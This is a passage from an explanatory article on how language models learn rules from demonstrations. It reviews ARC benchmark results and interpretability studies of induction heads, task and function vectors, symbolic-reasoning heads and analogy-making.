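Competition entries must solve a private set of tasks, and the winning programs in 2026 ran offline. On the older ARC-AGI-1, the newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all score 98.5%, so that test no longer distinguishes them. Weaker models still score far lower, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL from October 2026, which scored 22.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2.

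### What the high scores show

These scores are strong evidence that the best models can work out a rule from a few demonstrations, because the answers are not public, the tasks differ from one another, and a model that copied the nearest demonstration would fail most of them. Long reasoning explains only part of the scores, since o3 was already a reasoning model when it scored 3%.

Practice may also be part of the explanation. ARC publishes many tasks, and developers can generate more in the same format. A model that has trained on thousands of grid puzzles may know that reflections, rotations and falling blocks are likely, and so need fewer demonstrations to choose among them. In the odds formula, such training raises the prior of the rules that puzzle designers favour. The model still has to find the right combination from the demonstrations, but this involves more recognition than one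 might expect from a "new" rule. However, fine-tuning on *MatheMagic*'s rules hardly helped with a rule outside the training set, so practice does not always carry over, though that experiment used a much smaller model.

Some systems also make many attempts at each task. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes one, from the company Poetiq, in which a language model writes a program for each task. The system runs the program, checks it, has errors fixed and combines several independent runs. The demonstrations make the checking possible because a program that fails to reproduce them must be wrong. If a model wrote the right program one time in ten, 20 independent tries would include at least one right program 88% of the time, and checking against the demonstrations would discard most of the wrong ones.

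This use of repeated attempts is fairer than the best-of-eight score on GSM8K, which depended on knowing the answers. Here the check uses only the demonstrations in the prompt, so anyone could do the same with a real problem. But the check cannot discard a wrong program that happens to fit the demonstrations, such as the column-copying rule above. A high score from such a system reflects both the model and its search, and the same model could score much lower with a single attempt.

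Other systems adapt to each task while solving it, and Faisal attributes part of the competition's progress to this approach. If the adaptation changes the model's weights, the system learns from the demonstrations but not by in-context learning, so its score does not measure what the model could do with the same demonstrations in a prompt.

Success with demonstrations is also weak evidence that a model can find rules without them. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small interactive games with no stated rules or goals, so it must discover the rules by acting. In ARC Prize's results, Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. The strongest models do well on both. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on 96% of the levels, its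 predecessor needed fewer actions than the median person tested. The predecessor's score also depended on the set-up, rising from 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes to 99.9% when the system also preserved its earlier reasoning.

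## Evidence from inside the model

A high score on a puzzle test shows that a model found the rule, but not how it worked out the answer from the demonstrations. When a model's weights are public, researchers can record its calculations as it reads a prompt and change parts of them to see whether the answer changes.

A transformer stores a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's state, and updates it at each layer. Information passes between tokens only through attention heads, and each layer has several working in parallel. A head gives each earlier token a weight, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the current token's state. Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta, has 80 layers of 64 heads each, or 5,120 in total. The state of the prompt's last token determines what the model writes next.

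In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts and replace part of its internal activity in the second run with the same part from the first. If the second answer changes towards the first, that part carried information that affected the answer. In ablation, they disable an attention head, usually by replacing its output with its average over many prompts. In probing, they train a small separate classifier to predict some property from the model's internal activity. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, whereas the other two methods show whether it affects the answer.

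### Heads that copy

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a simple copying mechanism made of two heads in different layers. Given "kelp fig moss kelp", it predicts "fig":

1. The earlier head adds a record of the preceding token to each token's state. The state of "fig" now shows that "kelp" came before it.
2. At the second "kelp", the later head, called the induction head, gives most weight to the token whose record matches "kelp", which is "fig".
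3. The induction head copies "fig" to the output and so makes it a more likely next word.

In the tulip prompt, this mechanism would help the model reproduce the layout, because "is" followed "The answer" in both demonstrations. After "The answer is", it would also favour 27 and 42, the answers to the demonstration problems rather than the new one. Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads can also continue a pattern when the current token only resembles an earlier one.

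Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In those with more than one layer, the ability to use context improved suddenly, just as induction heads formed. Disabling these heads in small models removed much of that ability. They describe their evidence for large models as mainly correlational. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. A model can improve on this measure by picking up names and phrases that recur in a document, which is different from solving a new problem after seeing ten solved ones.

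### A code for the whole task

Two groups found in 2023 that models condense demonstrations into a single vector, or list of numbers. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, call it a task vector and extract it as follows:

1. They give the model demonstrations such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", then an unrelated input, "Plum →".
2. They save the state of the last arrow after one of the middle layers.
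3. They give the model only "Corn →" and overwrite the arrow's state at that layer with the saved one.

The model can now answer "Yellow", although the second prompt has no demonstrations and the saved state came from a prompt about plums. Across 18 simple tasks and seven open models, patching in the saved state kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary few-shot prompting. Accuracy with neither demonstrations nor patching was only 10 to 20%.

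The vector can also override the demonstrations. When the prompt showed how to pick the last item of a list but the researchers inserted the vector for picking the first, the model picked the first 78% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar code to particular heads. They recorded each head's average output on prompts that demonstrated a task, then shuffled the answers in the demonstrations so they no longer matched the inputs. On the shuffled prompts, they replaced one head's output at a time with its average and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, an open model with 448 heads, they added up the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effect to get a function vector. The table shows accuracy on six tasks, such as giving opposites, capitals or French translations, before and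 after they added the vector about a third of the way through the layers.

| Model | No demonstrations | With shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5 → 57.5 | 39.1 → 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7 → 57.1 | 32.5 → 90.7 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2 → 83.8 | 52.3 → 96.5 |

The test included only questions that the model answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so few-shot accuracy was 100% by construction. The vector alone therefore retained 55% of GPT-J's gain from demonstrations and 82% of Llama 2's. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J gave an antonym 2% of the time, but 53% with the antonym vector added.

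Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers a procedure rather than carrying it out. Adding it in the late layers has little effect, which suggests that the procedure runs in earlier layers. The models already knew opposites and capitals, so for these tasks the demonstrations mainly selected an existing ability. This is task recognition, which fits the Bayesian account of choosing among known tasks. Todd and colleagues could sometimes add two vectors to get one for a combined task, so the vectors may also help with new combinations of familiar operations.

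*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations before it. If the conjecture is right, it could be one reason learning curves flatten. If each demonstration contributed the same signal plus independent noise, four demonstrations would halve the noise left by one, and halving it again would take 16. Most of the gains would then come early, as they do in many few-shot curves.

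### Which heads matter for few-shot accuracy

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every attention head for both roles and put the top 2% on each score in the corresponding group. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the other five they overlapped by 5 to 15%. The scores were still related, since the typical function-vector head scored higher on induction than about 90 to 95% of all heads.

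They then disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads and tested the models with ten demonstrations. Disabling induction heads lowered accuracy, but disabling function-vector heads lowered it more. In models above one billion parameters, disabling only the induction heads that were not also top function-vector heads did about as much harm as disabling random heads. Disabling only the function-vector heads that were not also top induction heads still did considerable harm. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

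The comparison slightly favours function-vector heads because the criterion used to select them is closer to few-shot accuracy, which the test measures. Yin and Steinhardt selected these heads by their effect on the right answer in few-shot prompts, but selected induction heads by their response to repeated random tokens. They reduced this bias by selecting heads on 26 tasks and testing them on 19 others.

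Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones. By that measure, the result reversed in models above 345 million parameters, where induction heads mattered more. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

The developers of the Pythia models published versions from throughout training. In these versions, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, but no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the copying done by induction heads is a first step towards the more complex function-vector mechanism.

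### Heads that treat words as variables

Function vectors show that a model encodes the task, but not whether it can work out a rule that applies to any words. Yang, Campbell and colleagues tested this in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), using sequences of random tokens. In an ABA sequence the third token repeats the first, and in an ABB sequence it repeats the second. After two examples, such as "moss tin moss" and "plum rug plum", the model has to complete "lamp sky" with "lamp". Llama 3 70B got 95% of these problems right. Random tokens have no useful associations, so the model must rely on the pattern of repetition.

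Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of heads solve the problem in turn:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the third token of each example with the first two. They pass on which position it matches, and little about the word itself.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, find the pattern in these positions and predict that the next item will repeat the first.
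3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, look up the word in the first position of the new sequence, "lamp".

A well-designed patching test supports the first two steps. The second prompt is "tin moss moss", "rug plum plum", "sky lamp". Each example ends with the same word as in the first prompt, and the right answer is still "lamp", but the rule is ABB. Copying the heads' activity from the second prompt into the first should change nothing if the heads represent only words, but should make the model repeat the second item and answer "sky" if they represent the rule. Patching a small number of heads pushed the model towards "sky".

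Disabling the heads with the strongest effects quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero for each of the three groups. Disabling other heads in the same layers did so only when almost none of them were left.

The symbolic induction heads were largely the same heads that produce function vectors (the two scores had a correlation of 0.82). Their scores had almost no relation to those for ordinary induction (0.13). A function vector can therefore encode a pattern that the model has just found in the prompt, as well as the name of a familiar task. The heads also concentrated more weight on the relevant token in the second example than in the first, a small sign of what an added demonstration does.

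Yang and colleagues found that the first two groups still carry some information about the particular words, so the variables are not perfectly abstract. The rules are among the simplest possible, and the patching scores come from about 20 prompts that the model had solved.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks the size of the smallest GPT-2 on the same two rules, with one example in each prompt. To test whether a network used an abstract code, they replaced its average internal signal for one rule with the signal for the other and measured how often the answer switched to match, which they call the flip rate.

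| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 different training problems | Near 0% |
| 100,000 different training problems | 100% |
| 100 different tokens, two rules | 5% |
| 100 different tokens, ten rules | 95% |

The networks in the third row solved new problems of the same kind even though their flip rate was only 5%. They had learned a statistical shortcut, so we can't tell from a correct answer which mechanism produced it. After much longer training, they eventually learned the abstract code too.

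Networks without attention also reached a flip rate of 100%, so a network can build such a code without attention heads. The transformers matched only the first of Yang and colleagues' three stages. They applied the rule by gradually changing the state of the last token, without symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads.

### Matching two sets of relations

An analogy requires more than spotting a repeated word, since two situations may share relations but no elements. The tiny transformers that Minegishi and colleagues trained on two sets of entities learned to pair counterparts in two steps. First, the vectors for the two sets moved into matching arrangements. The network then found an entity's counterpart by adding a fixed vector f:

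vector of the counterpart ≈ vector of the entity + f.

This is a simple geometric version of Gentner's structure mapping. To track the first step, the researchers measured Dirichlet energy, the sum of the squared distances between counterparts. It fell substantially before the networks could solve the analogies.

They then gave Google's Gemma 2 models prompts that described relations among invented entities in two groups and asked for a missing counterpart. Here the distances shrank from layer to layer as the model processed a single prompt, and the probability of the right answer rose at about the same point. Tests with Llama models and with analogies in ordinary language gave similar results.

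In the large models, this is evidence that the two changes happen together, but Minegishi and colleagues did not alter the arrangement to see whether the answer changed, and they acknowledge that most of their evidence is correlational. In the main experiments with the tiny networks, a special token marked when an analogy was needed, and the two sets matched perfectly. Networks could still learn analogies without that token, but less easily. Performance fell when the researchers broke some of the correspondences, which is a concern because everyday analogies rarely match perfectly.

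### Finding a relation and failing to use it

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, looked for where analogies go wrong. They used problems such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They kept only problems for which the model knew both facts and could not guess the answer without the first pair. For each of three models, they compared 500 problems it solved with 500 it failed.

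The middle and upper layers contained information about the individual items in both solved and failed problems, but information about the relation between them, here "author of", was much weaker in the failed ones.

The researchers then tried two repairs on problems about authors, composers and official languages that the model had failed. To start, they replaced the first pair in the prompt with a pair from a problem the model had solved that had the same relation. If the model still failed, they used activation patching to copy the state of the second item ("Jane Austen") into the linking word "as".

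| Failures fixed | Llama 2 13B | Gemma 7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a new first pair | 32.3% | 38.4% | 35.6% |
| By patching, as a share of the rest | 25.9% | 38.1% | 30.5% |
| In total | 49.8% | 61.9% | 55.3% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that applying a relation is a separate difficulty for models, because at least 60% of the failures remained after the first repair. People mainly have difficulty noticing the relation, as in the tumour problem.

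Both repairs probably look more effective than they were. The researchers chose problems that the model had failed, so the model would have solved some of them after any change to the prompt. Replacing the first pair with one from another failed problem would have measured this effect. The patching figures also come from the best combination of layers among all those tried, so they are partly due to luck. The exact split between failures to find a relation and failures to apply it is therefore uncertain, although many failures clearly remained after both repairs.

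### More than memory, less than an algorithm

Olsson and colleagues claim that induction works for any tokens, which would make it a true algorithm. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Pythia and Llama models with patterns of random tokens, which the models are very unlikely to have memorised. Each score below is the percentage correct on 1,000 problems.

| Task | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
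|---|---|---|
| Continue a repeated sequence of ten tokens | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| The same, with ten unrelated tokens inserted each time | 70.7 | 93.7 |
| Return the first of four tokens | 77.8 | 87.8 |
| Return the second | 22.4 | 40.0 |
| Return the third | 29.7 | 33.8 |
| Return the fourth | 90.1 | 99.1 |

The result in the first row rules out pure memorisation. Models of every size also copied common tokens more reliably than rare ones, and further training did not remove the difference. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorisation but is not an independent symbolic algorithm.

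The effect of rare tokens is weak evidence for the second half of that conclusion. Rare tokens appear less often in training, so a model may represent them less precisely, and even an exact copying procedure would then make more mistakes with them.

On the position tasks, Pythia did no better than chance at returning the second of four tokens, although that rule is as simple as "return the fourth" and the demonstrations show it just as clearly. It had apparently learned to copy from the ends of a list rather than to count to a given place. These results are compatible with those of Yang and colleagues, who found symbol-like heads in a much larger model, with 70 billion parameters, and even there the variables kept traces of the words.

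### Information that a model holds but does not use

A model's internal states may contain an analogy that its answers do not reveal. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) compared probes with prompts on two tasks: finding stories that illustrate the same proverb, and finding phrases with parallel structure in Augustine's Latin sermons. The scores measure how well each method ranks the true matches above the others, with 1 as a perfect ranking.

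| Method | Stories | Parallel phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on small Llama 3 models | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Prompting the same family of models | 0.35 | 0.17–0.18 |
| Prompting GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Prompting Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The gap between probing and prompting appeared only for the sermons. The small models did equally badly on both measures for the stories, which are closer to analogies in the usual sense, so this experiment gives no sign of hidden knowledge of story analogies.

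The gap may not show hidden knowledge of parallel phrases either. A method that used only the distance between two phrases scored 0.98, better than any probe, because parallel phrases usually stand close together. The probes used states the model had computed from the whole sermon, and those states probably contain traces of position. But the prompts listed the candidates in random order to remove that clue. The small models may therefore have encoded where the phrases were without recognising that they were parallel.

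### From one-word answers to long solutions

Nearly all of these experiments test answers of a single word or token. Hendel and colleagues note that their method may not extend to arithmetic reasoning, where one vector may not be enough to specify the task. In the tulip problem, the model's state at the end of the prompt directly determines only the first word of the solution. Each later word also depends on the working written so far, so the multiplication may depend more on that working than on any representation formed from the demonstrations.

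A model could use the same code at every step, or it could state the rule in words early on and then follow them. Patching one state before the solution begins would not show which it does. There is slight evidence that a code can last longer than one word. When Todd and colleagues kept adding their vector for translating into French, GPT-J sometimes translated a whole sentence. None of the studies examined a reasoning model working through a long problem, and outside researchers cannot patch the strongest commercial models because their developers do not publish the weights.

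Most of the experiments also used a fixed number of demonstrations, such as two or ten, so they provide little evidence about the effect of adding more. Researchers could extract a vector after each added demonstration and measure how much of the model's task performance it restores. This would show whether the vector improves along with the model's accuracy.

The tripled leftovers would make a good task for this. Researchers could extract a vector from demonstrations that give answers without showing the working, then add it while the model solves the tulip problem with no demonstrations. An answer of 78 would show that the vector encoded the new rule, while 68 would suggest that it had only made the model do arithmetic.
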